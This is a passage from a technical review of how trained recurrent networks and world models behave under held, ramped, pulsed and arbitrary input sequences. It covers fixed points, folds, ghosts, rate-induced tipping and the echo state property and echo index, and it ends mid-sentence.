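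Driscoll and colleagues found shared structures in every network design they tried, including gated ones. However, none of their tasks produced a sustained oscillation. They also caution that fixed points may not describe the dynamics well when inputs change continuously, as in tracking a moving target.

### Does the ring survive the response period?

*Center-Manifold Reduction of Learning at Bifurcations* reports a different result for the same task, using a network trained on all 15 tasks. It varies the fixation input from 0, its value in the response period, to 1, its value in the memory period. At 0, continuation yields a single stable fixed point, and trajectories from different starting states converge to it. Near 1, there is a family of marginal fixed points, which neither attract nor repel along one direction, and the trajectories form a ring that preserves the stimulus. At intermediate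 values, branches of fixed points change stability.

In the same part of the range, the trajectories are also most sensitive to small changes in the network's weights. We would expect this near a bifurcation, but according to the study, changes in a slow manifold can produce similar peaks in sensitivity.

The two studies vary the same input, so the choice of interpolation can't explain why one finds a ring in the response period and the other a single point. They don't strictly contradict each other, because they analyse different networks. Training on 15 tasks instead of one could explain only part of the difference, because the network in the silencing experiment had also learned 15 tasks, and its fixed points still turned towards the output during the response.

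The search tolerance may matter more. A search that accepts q up to 10⁻³ can return a loop of points that are slow but not fixed, whereas continuation follows solutions of the fixed-point equation. The response period in MemoryPro lasts only 300 to 700 milliseconds, so a network can give the right answer even if its state would later drift to a single point.

In *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025) found a loop of this kind in the memory period of a 256-unit multitask network from Driscoll and colleagues. With the memory input held, the loop contained only two exact fixed points, one stable and one unstable, connected by a slow path on each side. Near the stable point, the state approaches the loop about 100 times as fast as it moves along it, so every position on the loop looks fixed during a trial. If the input stayed constant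 for long enough, almost every stored direction would end up at the same stable point.

Marraffa and colleagues argue that we should expect trained networks to have attracting loops rather than continuous rings of exact fixed points. A small change in the weights can destroy such a ring, but a loop that strongly attracts nearby states survives the change.

They examined only the memory input, so their result does not show what happens during the response. A loop with one stable fixed point must also have an unstable one, from which states on either side move away in opposite directions around the loop. The center-manifold study mentions only a stable point at fixation 0. Either the loop no longer exists in its network at that input, or the search missed the unstable point. Running both methods on the same network with the same tolerance would show which explanation is correct.

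Over a short rollout of a world model, the slow loop describes the memory better than its two fixed points do. But if the agent may hold an action indefinitely, the exact fixed points determine where the state ends up.

### Folds along a slow manifold

The main example in Marraffa and colleagues is a 100-unit decision-making network. It receives two sensory inputs, s₁ and s₂, each positive or negative, and a one-hot context input that selects one of them. The output should take the sign of the selected input.

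Earlier work had explained this network with a line attractor, a line of slow points that attracts the state when the sensory inputs are off. Marraffa and colleagues looked instead for an exactly invariant curve, meaning that a state on the curve stays on it. They started at a fixed point and found the direction in which nearby states return to it most slowly or move away. They then fitted a curve to simulated trajectories, keeping it tangent to that direction at the fixed point. Finally, they fitted an equation for the motion along the curve, which reduced 100 variables to one. With the sensory inputs on, the predicted trajectories had a normalised error of about 0.03.

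With the sensory inputs off, researchers found a stable fixed point near the state in which each trial begins. The network's state approaches this point much more slowly along one direction than along all the others. They argue that the reported line attractor is the slow manifold attached to this stable point. The state quickly reaches the manifold and then moves slowly along it towards the fixed point, so a search for slow points returns a whole line. If the input is held for a long time, a true line attractor would preserve the state's position on the line, but on this manifold the position is gradually lost.

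The network also has two stable fixed points that correspond to the two decisions. Marraffa and colleagues selected s₂ through the context input, held s₁ at 0.036, and raised s₂ from −0.15 to 0.15. The two decision points stayed where they were. Four folds occurred between them, all with s₂ between about −0.015 and 0.020. Two of the folds each created a stable and an unstable fixed point, and the other two each removed such a pair. As a result, different unstable points separate the decisions at clearly negative and clearly positive values of s₂.

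The network was trained on inputs of ±0.009, ±0.036 and ±0.15, so only the weakest values lie inside this range. A scan in steps of 0.05 would test at most one value in it, so it could show that the fixed points had changed but not how.

The slow manifold persists through all four folds. Marraffa and colleagues showed this by computing eigenvalues at the fixed points on the manifold and checking that states approach it faster than they contract along it. A standard theorem then guarantees that a small change of input can bend the manifold but not destroy it. The theorem applies between folds. A separate argument covers the folds themselves, where fixed points appear and disappear along the curve, much as they do on the line of states of a single tanh unit.

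Position along such a curve can therefore be a more durable description than a list of fixed points. Fixed points still have to be found, because the method starts from a known one. If that point disappears in a fold, the fitted equation no longer applies. Marraffa and colleagues could not fit one equation to the whole range of s₂, so they used separate ones. Their main analysis also keeps the inputs constant, although they treat small, bounded noise as a disturbance.

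Held inputs can also determine which oscillation a network produces. Another 100-unit network, trained to produce sine waves, had an unstable fixed point surrounded by an attracting loop, and the input set how fast the state moved around the loop. For one input, a two-variable model of the network predicted a frequency of 1.92 Hz, compared with 1.91 Hz in the full network.

### Opposite outcomes without a bifurcation

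Marraffa and colleagues also set the sensory inputs to −0.15 and 0.15, so that the two contexts called for opposite decisions, and blended one context input into the other. The number and stability of the fixed points stayed the same throughout, but the unstable point between the decisions moved along the slow manifold. Halfway through the blend, states that started near zero switched from reaching one decision to reaching the other.

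Driscoll and colleagues found the same mechanism in a network that learned both MemoryPro and MemoryAnti, a task in which the correct response is in the direction opposite to the stimulus. During the stimulus period, every blend of the two rules had two stable fixed points with an unstable one between them. As the blend changed, the unstable point shifted, and the network's state went to one stable point in MemoryPro and to the other in MemoryAnti.

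Two actions can have matching sets of attractors and still send the same starting state to opposite attractors, as in the single tanh unit. A comparison of actions therefore has to include the unstable fixed points that mark the basin boundaries.

The direction in which an input first pushes the state also does not reliably show where the state will end up. In the decision network, an input of s₂ = 0.036 pushed the state along the slow manifold towards the wrong decision. But the state was still in the basin of attraction of the correct decision, and ended there.

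Blending two rules sometimes moved a fixed point abruptly. In a 128-unit network trained on all 15 tasks, Driscoll and colleagues blended the rules for DelayAnti, which requires a delayed response opposite to the stimulus, and ReactPro, which requires an immediate response in the same direction as the stimulus. Partway through the blend, the relevant fixed point jumped to a distant location and its largest eigenvalue crossed the stability threshold. They interpret this as a bifurcation.

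This evidence is weaker than tracing a single fixed point continuously would provide. Up to hundreds of other fixed points were moving at the same time, so the study followed only the one nearest to the network's state at the end of the period. A different fixed point can also become the nearest because the state has crossed a basin boundary, even if that fixed point existed all along.

Driscoll and colleagues interpolate linearly between the inputs for two tasks and treat a structure as shared if no bifurcation occurs along the way. If one occurs, they leave the question open, because another path between the inputs might avoid bifurcations and checking every path is impossible. A path without bifurcations also doesn't prove that two attractors play the same role, as the path around the folds of the single tanh unit showed.

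### Fixed points that lose stability during training

*On the Dynamics of Learning Time-Aware Behavior with RNNs* (DelMastro, Arora and colleagues, 2023) tracked held-input fixed points during training. The networks had 32 tanh units and received random sequences of two symbols, a and b. Each day lasted ten steps, half light and half dark. The correct output for b was always 2, while the correct output for a was 1 in the light half and 2 in the dark half. The input did not include the time of day, so the network had to keep track of it in its hidden state.

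At the start of training, each symbol had a single stable fixed point. The networks soon got b right, but at the fixed point for a they gave both outputs a probability of about one half. Later, the leading eigenvalues at these points became complex and grew in magnitude, so the state spiralled inwards more and more slowly. When the magnitude passed 1, the fixed point became unstable and a lasting oscillation appeared around it, with a period that approached ten steps as training continued. In the terms used for held actions, this is a Neimark–Sacker bifurcation with the weights as the parameter instead of the input.

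Across 15 training runs, the magnitude averaged close to 1 when accuracy on symbol a passed 75%. It was somewhat larger when training sequences had 180 steps instead of 60. This timing fits the idea that the oscillation serves as the clock. So do the hidden states of the trained networks, which formed two rings, one per symbol, with the position on the ring giving the time of day. But DelMastro and colleagues did not test whether learning fails when the bifurcation is blocked.

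The inputs in this experiment changed at random from step to step. A given ten-step day had a 1 in 512 chance of containing only one of the symbols, so the input was almost never held for a full day. The networks' states during random sequences still stayed close to the orbits found by holding each symbol, so held-input structure can be informative even when inputs switch rapidly. The states probably stayed close because both symbols advance the clock at the same rate, which means a switch moves the state from one ring to the other without changing the clock time. Two actions in a world model need not be matched in this way.

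In a variant of the task, most inputs are a blank symbol, and the correct response to the symbol *a* depends on how long ago the last non-blank symbol arrived. The trained networks had four stable fixed points: one for *a*, one for *b* and two for the blank symbol. The second fixed point for the blank symbol appeared after an average of 89 out of about 450 training iterations, when accuracy also began to improve.

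These fixed points encode which output is current, but not how much time has passed. How far the state has moved towards a fixed point encodes the elapsed time, and this information is lost once the state arrives. A world model could use the same scheme to represent, for example, how long a door has been open. A list of its fixed points would then not show that the model represents this time.

DelMastro and colleagues saw similar learning in GRUs on the day-and-night task, but they warn that the approach may not carry over to other tasks and that repeating the search throughout longer training may take too much computation. Their results also imply that a held-input analysis can become outdated as training continues. For example, DreamerV3 keeps training its world model while the agent acts, so an attractor found at one checkpoint may be unstable at the next.

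### Learning the fixed points together with the network

To avoid having to choose among fixed points after training, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021), in *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, train the network and its approximation together. A small auxiliary network E takes the current approximate state y and returns a nearby expansion point e, which should be a fixed point or a slow point. The approximation then takes one linear step around it:

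y[t+1] = e + J(y[t] − e) + B(u[t] − u*), with e = E(y[t]).

J and B are the derivatives of the update map f with respect to the hidden state and the input, both evaluated at e and a reference input u*, which is generally zero or the value of a constant context input. As y moves, E can return a different point, so the model switches between linear systems.

Training minimises four terms together. Two are the task losses of the recurrent network and the approximation. The third penalises |f(e, u*) − e|² so that e is nearly stationary, and the fourth penalises differences between y and the true hidden state. Because the two systems share recurrent weights, the penalties also push the network towards dynamics that linear pieces can describe.

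Smith and colleagues tested this with 100-unit GRUs trained to store three bits. The networks developed eight marginally stable fixed points, typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1. A separate numerical search confirmed that the expansion points matched these fixed points.

The usual method, which linearises an ordinary network around the nearest fixed point, had to restart from the true hidden state at every step because its errors otherwise accumulated until the trajectory diverged. The jointly trained model ran through whole trials without restarting and still had a much lower average error over ten random initialisations.

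This study addresses a slightly different question from the others. It shows that a network trained with the penalties can solve the task in a way that fixed points describe well, but not that a network trained without them does. Applying the method to a finished world model would mean retraining it with the penalties, which would produce a different model.

Another restriction is that the fixed points are those for the reference input u*, and any other input only adds a linear term that leaves J unchanged. This approximation can fail when an action removes an attractor. For example, the tanh unit with a recurrent weight of 1.5 rests at 0.859 when the input is zero. Under a held input of −0.25, which lies beyond the fold, the linear approximation around 0.859 predicts that the unit will settle at about 0.75, but it actually settles at −0.928. Joint training would penalise this kind of error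 if the training sequences held such an input for long enough, but not if they never included one.

### Inputs and attractors outside the search

For tasks with piecewise-constant inputs, held-input analysis led Driscoll and colleagues to predict which tasks a network would learn quickly, and it gave Marraffa and colleagues equations that reproduce the network's trajectories. But these studies sample the input space sparsely, and a safety claim about a world model also has to cover untested inputs. The 15 rule inputs alone form 105 pairs, and each pair is connected by one straight path and infinitely many curved ones.

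The searches can also miss attractors under the inputs they do cover. They usually start from states that the network visited during its task, so they may have no starting point near an attractor that the network reaches only after an unusual series of actions. This is a particular concern if a new policy will use the model, because that policy may choose actions in an order that the old one never did.

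Whether the state gets close to an attractor also depends on how long the input is held. In MemoryPro, the stimulus and the delay each last between 200 and 1,600 milliseconds, which gives the state time to approach the current attractor. If an agent chooses a new action at every step, the state may never have enough time. Even if holding any one action leads to a stable fixed point, a sequence that mixes those actions may not.

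## Actions that change slowly, ramp or come in short pulses

If the action changes before the hidden state has settled, the state follows a fixed point that keeps moving. When that point moves slowly and attracts strongly, the state stays near it, so the fixed points found with inputs held constant still show roughly where the state is.

### How far the state lags behind

Let x̄[t] be the stable fixed point under the input u[t]. Suppose that each update multiplies the state's distance from this point by at most m, with m below 1, and that the point moves by at most d between steps. Let e[t] be the distance that remains after the update with u[t]. Just before that update, the state was within e[t−1] of the old fixed point, and therefore within e[t−1] + d of the new one. Hence

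e[t] ≤ m(e[t−1] + d).

Applying this repeatedly, the initial error dies away like mᵗ, and the bound settles at

m d / (1 − m).

With m = 0.9 and d = 0.01, the state ends up within 0.09 of the fixed point. Raising m to 0.99 raises the bound to 0.99, which barely constrains a unit whose values only range from −1 to 1.

Suppose the input to the tanh unit with recurrent weight w = 1.5 falls from 0 to −0.15 in steps of 0.001. The upper fixed point moves by at most 0.00124 per step and the slope there, m, stays below 0.651, so the state never lags the fixed point by more than 0.0023. Closer to the fold at u = −0.2075, the lag grows because the state returns to the fixed point more slowly and the fixed point itself moves faster. The movement formula gives a factor of 1/(1 − m) for the faster movement, and the slower return contributes roughly the same factor again, so for a given change of input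 per step, the lag grows roughly as 1/(1 − m)².

The bound requires the contraction to hold out to a distance of d/(1 − m), since the state can be that far from the fixed point just before an update. In more than one dimension, m can't simply be the largest eigenvalue, because some displacements from a stable fixed point can grow before they shrink. *Rate-induced Tipping in Discrete-time Dynamical Systems* (Kiers, 2019) handles this by measuring distance differently near a fixed point and by looking at several updates together. The paper proves that when the input moves smoothly between two limits along a path of stable fixed points, the state stays as close to the path as one likes if the input changes slowly enough.

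Discrete actions can't change slowly. A switch from one to another moves the fixed point by some distance D at once, and the state can catch up only while the new action is held. If every action lasts at least k steps, the distance left just before the next switch settles below mᵏD/(1 − mᵏ). For m = 0.9 and D = 0.5, this bound is 0.27 with k = 10 and 0.003 with k = 50. This again assumes that the state is close enough to the new fixed point for the contraction to apply. If the switch leaves the state in another basin, holding the action longer won't bring it to that fixed point.

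### Crossing a fold

When the input crosses a fold, the attractor disappears but the state doesn't leave at once. Near the place where the two fixed points met, the update has the form

x[t+1] = x[t] + a + b x[t]²,

where x is now the distance from the slowest point, a is the movement per step there, and b says how quickly the movement grows on either side. Both are positive. If the steps are small, x changes at a rate of about a + bx² per step. The time needed to pass from far on one side to far on the other is the integral of 1/(a + bx²) over all x, which is

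π / √(ab).

The state spends half of this time within √(a/b) of the slowest point.

For the tanh unit with w = 1.5, the state moves slowest where the slope of the map equals 1. Measured in the direction of travel, b is 0.866 and a is how far u is past the fold, divided by 1.5. At u = −0.3, a is 0.0616 and the passage takes about 14 steps. At u = −0.21, a is 0.0016 and the passage takes about 83 steps.

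A rollout of 15 steps, one fewer than DreamerV3's prediction horizon, is too short to distinguish such a ghost from an attractor. If the unit starts at 0.859, where it rests without input, and u is held at −0.21, then after 15 steps the state is at 0.623 and moving by about 0.003 per step. With u = −0.20, which has an attractor on that side, the state is at 0.659 and moving by about 0.001 per step. Both trajectories are still slowing down at that point, but the first crosses zero after almost 80 steps and ends up at the lower attractor, while the second settles at 0.649.

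If the update gate has a constant value g, it multiplies both a and b, so the passage time grows by a factor of 1/g. A gate of 0.1 lengthens the passage at u = −0.3 from 14 steps to about 136.

When the input keeps moving past the fold, the state leaves late. If a grows by ρ per step, solving the same equation gives a delay of about 2.34/(bρ)^(1/3) steps after the fold. For the tanh unit with u falling by 0.001 per step, the delay is about 28 steps, and u has reached −0.236 by then. A ramp one eighth as fast doubles the delay, but u overshoots the fold by only a quarter as much. Reading the threshold off a ramp therefore places the fold too far out, by an amount that grows with the ramp's speed.

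### Networks that use ghosts to wait

Trained networks can use this slow passage. In *Ghost mechanism*, Dinc, Cirakman and colleagues (2025) define a ghost in a network of any size as a slow point that is stable in every direction except the direction of travel. Nearby states funnel into a one-dimensional channel, where the position κ changes at the rate r + κ² and r is the product of a and b. They start the state at the slowest point, so their escape time is π/(2√r), half the time of the full passage. Since r depends only on the speed and curvature at the slow point, an analyst can estimate the escape time without running the network that long.

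In one study, networks of 100 units were trained on delayed-response tasks. In one task, the network received one of two cues and had to report it after a pause. A fully connected network first developed two new fixed points, which let it map each cue to the right answer, and later a ghost that delayed the response to one of the cues. For the other cue, the network delayed its response by taking a curved route through state space. Ghosts are therefore one way such networks can time a response, but not the only one. The search for ghosts used zero input, so it doesn't show how they would move if the input were held at other values.

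Their one-dimensional model also shows why training may not correct a ghost that lasts too long. The model has to switch its output on at time T, and each trial ends at 2T. If r falls below a quarter of its ideal value, the state escapes only after the trial ends. The gradient of the loss is then zero, so training gets no signal that the state would ever leave. The gradient is exactly zero only if the output is either fully on or fully off, and Dinc and colleagues found that less confident outputs let networks recover. A world model trained on short sequences could have a similar problem, because a ghost that outlasts every training sequence fits the data as well as an attractor does.

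### Losing an attractor without a bifurcation

A state can also stop tracking an attractor that still exists if the input changes too fast. *Parameter shifts for nonautonomous systems in low dimension* (Ashwin, Perryman and Wieczorek, 2015) formally defines this rate-induced tipping for continuous-time systems. The input moves from one limit to another along a path on which the fixed point stays stable. At low speeds the state ends at the fixed point that the path leads to, but at some higher speed it ends elsewhere.

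The single tanh unit with w = 1.5 can't tip in this way. As long as u stays above −0.2075, every update sends states above 0.577 to states above 0.577, however fast u changes. Adding a second variable s that slowly tracks the input makes tipping possible:

x[t+1] = tanh(1.5x[t] + u[t] − s[t])

s[t+1] = s[t] + 0.1(u[t] − s[t])

When the input u is held constant, s settles at u and the two cancel. The fixed points of x are therefore −0.859, 0 and 0.859 for every held action, and their eigenvalues don't change either, so a scan over held actions finds no bifurcation. If x starts at the upper fixed point and u falls from 0 to −0.6 in 60 equal steps, x stays above zero and returns to 0.859. If u makes the same drop in a single step, x falls below zero four updates later and settles at −0.859.

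The lag determines the critical speed. When u falls by δ per step, s trails it by up to 10δ, and x responds as if its input were −10δ. On a long ramp, x therefore loses its attractor once 10δ exceeds 0.2075, which happens when u falls faster than about 0.021 per step. The first paper on rate-induced tipping by Ashwin, Wieczorek and co-authors treated steady ramps of this kind. According to *Detecting transient rate-tipping using Steklov averages and Lyapunov vectors* (2017), that paper derived a relationship between the critical rate and how closely the state tracks the moving equilibrium.

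Testing only the slowest and fastest input changes can miss tipping at speeds in between. Ashwin and colleagues constructed a one-dimensional system that follows its fixed point when the input changes slowly, tips over a middle range of speeds, and ends at the right fixed point again at still higher speeds. They also proved that a one-dimensional system in continuous time cannot tip if the current attractor's basin always contains all of the attractor's earlier positions.

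That condition fails for systems that update in steps, as Kiers shows with a one-dimensional map. Its stable fixed point sits at the value of the input λ, and its basin runs from λ − 4 to λ + 5. The input rises from 0 to 3 and returns, so the basin always contains every earlier position of the fixed point. But if the rise lasts only one step, the update sends the state from 0 to 6. By then λ is back at 0, so 6 lies outside the basin and the state diverges to infinity. The discrete update lets the state jump over the basin boundary, which it would have to cross gradually in continuous time.

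For maps, a stronger condition rules out tipping at any speed of change. The condition is that the state starts in a region that every successive input maps into itself, and that this region, which may grow over time, stays inside the final attractor's basin. For the single tanh unit, the interval above 0.577 is such a region.

Kiers also compares a continuous system with a map that solves the same equation exactly but holds the input constant during each time unit. With the same fast change in input, the continuous system ends at the expected attractor and the map ends at a different one. Similarly, a world model that receives one action per step could end at a different attractor from an environment whose control signal changes between steps, even if the model perfectly predicts the effect of every action that is held constant.

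### Pulses and the smallest sufficient push

A short pulse can push the state into another basin, as three inputs of u = 1 in a row did in the earlier example with w = 2. With w = 1.5 and an input of zero before and after the pulse, a unit resting at 0.859 switches if a negative pulse drives the state below zero before it ends. The smallest sufficient size depends on how long the pulse lasts:

| Length of pulse | Smallest sufficient size of the negative input |
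|---|---|
| 1 step | 1.29 |
| 2 steps | 0.74 |
| 4 steps | 0.46 |
| 8 steps | 0.31 |
| no time limit | 0.21 |

The last row is the fold threshold. Whether the agent can switch the unit therefore depends on the limit on duration as well as the limit on the size of each action.

*Interpreting recurrent neural networks behaviour via excitable network attractors* uses such pushes to describe a whole network as a directed graph. The nodes are the stable fixed points at zero input, and an arrow from one to another means that a push can carry the state between them in that direction. Each arrow has an excitability threshold, the shortest distance from the first fixed point to the basin of the second. The threshold can differ greatly between the two directions. In a hand-designed network of two units, it was 0.49 for one transition and 1.39 for the reverse.

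Inputs may be unable to push the state along the shortest path out of a basin. The study therefore also defines an input-driven threshold, which counts only states that can be reached from the fixed point with an allowed input. This threshold is always at least as large as the geometric one. For a world model, the input-driven threshold is the relevant one for pushes by actions, while the geometric threshold gives a worst case for disturbances in any direction.

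The main test used a network of 500 units that stored two bits. At each step the input was zero with probability 0.9, and otherwise a one-step pulse that set one of the bits. To estimate the thresholds, the researchers recorded how pulses moved the state near each fixed point and found the few directions that accounted for most of this movement. They then started the network from a grid of states along those directions and ran it without input to see where each one ended up. The fixed points lay almost exactly in a plane, and the state spent most of its time near that plane, but the pulses switched it between fixed points by pushing it out of the plane. A projection onto only the directions of greatest variation would therefore leave out the path the state takes when an input changes the memory.

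The graph also showed why one network, which performed well on average, briefly gave an output of about (−0.84, −0.40) where the correct answer was (−1, −1). The search found two stable fixed points that the task didn't need and that the average error hadn't revealed. One of them produced the wrong output, and an ordinary pulse could move the state there from the correct fixed point. Later pulses tended to move the state from these spurious points back to the correct ones, so the error was temporary.

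Two networks with similarly low training error also differed in how much noise they tolerated. Performance broke down at a noise level of 0.08 in the network that had arrows for transitions the task didn't require, and at 0.14 in the network without such arrows. This fits the idea that nearby basins make a network fragile, but two networks are too few to establish it.

The graph is a good summary only if the state returns close to a fixed point between pulses. With a pulse on one step in ten, the state often had time to return. If a second pulse arrives before the state has returned, the distance to the boundary may be much smaller than the threshold. The grid can also miss a narrow basin, so a missing arrow is weak evidence that no input can cause that transition.

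### Actions that repeat in a cycle

If the actions repeat with a period of T steps, as they might in a steady walking gait, one can apply all T updates in order and treat the result as a single map:

P(x) = f(… f(f(x, u[0]), u[1]) …, u[T−1]).

This once-per-period map P has no external input, so the definitions for held inputs apply again. A fixed point of P corresponds to a response that repeats every T steps. Its stability depends on the eigenvalues of the product of the T Jacobians along the cycle, taken in the order of the updates.

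The tanh unit with w = 1.5 has only one fixed point when its input is held at either 0.3 or −0.3. When the input alternates between these values at each step, the unit has two stable responses, one moving between 0.900 and 0.782 and the other between −0.900 and −0.782. The slopes at the two points of each cycle multiply to 0.17, so both responses are strongly stable. If each input instead lasts 20 steps, the state has time to pass the ghost, and only one response remains, which swings between 0.936 and −0.936. The set of attractors therefore depends on both the actions and how fast they cycle.

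Nikiforou, Mediano and Shanahan (2017), in *An Investigation of the Dynamical Transitions in Harmonically Driven Random Networks*, drove large, untrained continuous-time networks with a sine wave and varied the ratio between the network's time constant and the wave's period. In a network of 200 units with fairly weak connections, they tracked a stable fixed point across the full range of inputs. When the wave was slow, the network's state stayed close to the moving fixed point, as the lag bound would suggest. With faster waves, the state fell further behind. At very high speeds, its movement along the fixed point's path shrank towards the centre, because the input reversed before the network could respond.

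With stronger connections, the wave drove the network through bifurcations in every cycle. The network had a stable fixed point when the input was strong, but only saddles when the input was near zero. The response to a slow wave was still a simple loop. In a network of 800 units, small changes in the wave's speed produced responses of very different shapes, which Nikiforou and colleagues interpret as different attractors.

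The simulations are too short to confirm that interpretation. With the reported settings, the network's time constant was about 1,400 simulation steps in the range where the shapes changed. The first 1,500 steps were discarded and only the next 2,000 were analysed, so some of the shapes may be transients. A much longer run, with the state recorded once per period, would help to check this, because the recorded states would settle on a single point if the response had the same period as the wave but would keep drifting during a transient.

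## Attractors under an arbitrary action sequence

If the actions repeat every T steps, the map that advances the state by one full period can still have fixed points. An arbitrary sequence need not repeat, so there may be no such map, and usually no single state stays fixed throughout the sequence either. Suppose a tanh network with recurrent weights W and input weights B has the same fixed point x̄ under two inputs u and v. Then tanh(Wx̄ + Bu) = tanh(Wx̄ + Bv), and since tanh is one-to-one, Bu = Bv. No state can therefore be fixed under two actions for which Bu and Bv differ. The network can still have an attractor under a varying input, in the form of a whole trajectory that other trajectories approach.

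### Entire solutions

Write Φ(t, s, x) for the state at time t of a network that was in state x at time s and received the inputs u[s] to u[t−1] in between:

Φ(t, s, x) = f(… f(f(x, u[s]), u[s+1]) …, u[t−1]).

This composed map depends only on the number of steps, t − s, when the action is held fixed, but it also depends on when the run starts if the input varies. In a Dreamer-style model the input includes the latent z, so two runs share an input sequence only if they share both the latents and the actions. If m(h) replaces the latent, the runs only need to share the actions.

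An entire solution is a sequence of states x*[t] that satisfies x*[t+1] = f(x*[t], u[t]) for every integer t, negative as well as positive. A fixed point under a held action is an entire solution in which the state stays the same.

A recurrent model can be run forward from any state, but not every state can be traced back indefinitely. For example, if the unit tanh(0.5x) with no input is at 0.4 now, it must have been at 0.847 one step ago and at 2.49 the step before. It can't have been at 2.49, because tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1. Only the state 0 can be traced back indefinitely, so this unit's only entire solution is to stay at 0.

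At least one entire solution exists if the state space X is closed and bounded and f is continuous. Starting the network from every state in X at time s gives a set of possible states at time t. Starting one step earlier can remove states from this set but cannot add any, because the network may not reach every state in X by time s. These nested sets always have at least one state in common. *Echo State Property Linked to an Input* (Manjunath and Jaeger, 2013) shows that the common states are exactly those that some entire solution passes through at time t.

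Ceni and colleagues prove that these sets of common states, one for each t, form the pullback attractor, which can contain far more than the stable responses. For the tanh unit with recurrent weight 1.5 and no input, it is the whole interval from −0.859 to 0.859. Every state between 0 and either endpoint lies on a trajectory that left the unstable point at 0 in the infinite past and approaches that endpoint.

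### Attraction from the past and into the future

An entire solution x*[t] can attract other states in two senses. Forward attraction means that, for a fixed starting time s, a run gets closer and closer to x*[t] as t grows. Pullback attraction means that, for a fixed present time t, the run's state at t gets closer and closer to x*[t] as s moves further into the past.

Under a held action the two tests agree, since only the number of steps matters. Under a varying input they can disagree completely. Ceni and colleagues take their example from earlier work by Kloeden and co-authors:

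x[t+1] = tanh(u[t] x[t] / (1 + |x[t]|)),

with u = 1/1.5 before time 0 and u = 1.5 from time 0 onwards.

Before time 0, every update shrinks the state by a factor of at least 1.5. A nonzero state traced backwards therefore grows until it exceeds 1, within 18 steps even for a state of 0.001. So the only entire solution is x = 0 at all times.

This solution passes the pullback test at every t. Even at t = 25, a run that started early enough is close to zero, because it shrank more before time 0 than it grew afterwards. But from time 0 onwards the slope at zero is 1.5, so nearby states move away from zero, and every nonzero state ends near 0.411 or −0.411. Even a run that starts at time −10 and is within 0.018 of zero when the input changes ends at one of those two values, unless it is exactly at zero.

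The only entire solution attracts in the past and repels in the future, so a real run almost never follows it. Forward attraction is the relevant test because a rollout starts at a definite time and continues from there. In *Echoes of the Past*, Ortega and Rossmannek (2025) likewise argue that forward attraction matters in practice because the first state is a guess, and forward attraction makes the effect of that guess fade over time.

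Forward attraction alone doesn't guarantee a unique entire solution either. Ortega and Rossmannek take the map that sends x to x² on the interval from 0 to 1 and join the two ends to make a circle. Every state approaches the joined point, so any two runs converge. But the map is invertible, so every state has an infinite past and there are infinitely many entire solutions. Convergence can also take arbitrarily long. A state of 0.999 needs ten updates to fall to 0.36, and states closer to 1 need more.

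### The echo state property

Researchers have long considered a recurrent network reliable if it responds uniquely to its input. *The “echo state” approach to analysing and training recurrent neural networks* (Jaeger, 2001) introduced the echo state property, defined for a network together with a range of allowed inputs. The property requires every infinite history of inputs from that range to be compatible with only one current state. The paper also listed several conditions as equivalent, but *Erratum note for the techreport, The “echo state” approach* (Jaeger, 2020) explains that one of them was too weak.

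Manjunath and Jaeger argue that specifying only the range of the input leaves out too much. The tanh curve is steepest around zero, so differences between states are most likely to survive under a constant input of zero. If the range includes zero, the network must have the echo state property under that constant input, even if no application ever holds the input there. They therefore define the property for a single input sequence, under which the network must have exactly one entire solution. The 2001 property holds for a range if and only if the new one holds for every sequence with values in that range.

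They also prove a zero-one law. If the inputs come from an ergodic source, roughly a random process whose long-run statistics are the same in almost every sequence, then the echo state property holds with probability one or with probability zero. This is useful for an agent that explores with random actions, but it doesn't apply directly to a policy that reads the model's hidden state, because the source of the actions then reacts to the network. Even when the property holds with probability one, it can still fail for some sequences. For example, an agent that picks its actions at random has probability zero of repeating one action forever, but a claim about all sequences has to cover that case.

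The example whose solution repels in the future has the echo state property when the property is defined for a single input sequence. If the property holds for every input sequence with values in a closed and bounded set, the unique solution also attracts forwards in time, at a speed that doesn't depend on the starting time. Jaeger proved this result, and Ceni and colleagues give a new proof. Their example fails the stronger condition because a set that contains 1/1.5 and 1.5 also allows the input to stay at 1.5 forever, and −0.411, 0 and 0.411 are then all fixed points.

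Suppose the state space is closed and bounded, and the set of admissible action sequences is compact and stays the same when all its sequences shift in time. Ortega and Rossmannek's results then imply that if every sequence has a unique entire solution, for any tolerance there is a number of steps N after which trajectories from any two starting states under the same sequence agree to within that tolerance. The same N works for every admissible sequence.

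The set of admissible sequences can fail to be compact when a rule defines it. The rule "no action lasts forever" allows runs of 10, 100 or 1,000 identical actions, and sequences that start with longer and longer runs of the same action approach one in which the action never changes. That limit is not admissible, so the set is not compact and there may be no common N. The rule "no action lasts more than ten steps" does give a compact set if the set of actions is finite.

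### Counting the stable responses

A network that has to remember something should not have a unique response. If two earlier situations require different predictions under the same later actions, the hidden states must remain different. Ceni and colleagues therefore count the stable responses instead of requiring only one.

They call an entire solution x* uniformly attracting if nearby states approach it within a number of steps that doesn't depend on when the run starts. Formally, x* needs a neighbourhood B[s] at every time s, with each update sending B[s] into B[s+1], such that the largest remaining distance after k steps,

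sup |Φ(s+k, s, y) − x*[s+k]| over all times s and all states y in B[s],

goes to zero as k grows. Such a solution attracts both forwards and in the pullback sense.

The echo index of a network under one input sequence is n if n uniformly attracting solutions x₁, …, xₙ meet two conditions:

- For every η > 0, one can choose their neighbourhoods so that at each time they leave out less than a volume η of the state space.
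- The distance between any two of the solutions always stays above some fixed positive number.

A small volume must be left out because states near a border between basins can take arbitrarily long to move away from the border. In a two-unit network that Ceni and colleagues simulated, two starting states that differed by 10⁻¹¹ moved along the border together for about 230 steps before they separated and went to different responses.

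With recurrent weight 1.5 and no input, the tanh unit has echo index 2. The fixed point at zero is also an entire solution, but it doesn't count because nearby states move away from it. The index can differ from the number of attractors even when the input is held constant. The map tanh(−2x) has one attractor, a cycle between 0.958 and −0.958, but its echo index is 2 because two runs that start at opposite points of the cycle never meet.

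An echo index of 1 also differs from the echo state property. The example of Kloeden and co-authors has the property but no echo index, because its only entire solution doesn't attract uniformly. Conversely, repeatedly applying the map x ↦ x(2 − x) on the interval [0, 1] makes every state except 0 converge to 1. The echo index is therefore 1, but the echo state property fails because staying at 0 is a second entire solution. The difference is harmless here, since a randomly chosen start is exactly 0 with probability zero.

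### The same network with weaker and stronger inputs

Ceni and colleagues changed the echo index of a network without touching its recurrent weight. They used a single unit,

x[t+1] = tanh(1.01 x[t] + γu[t]),

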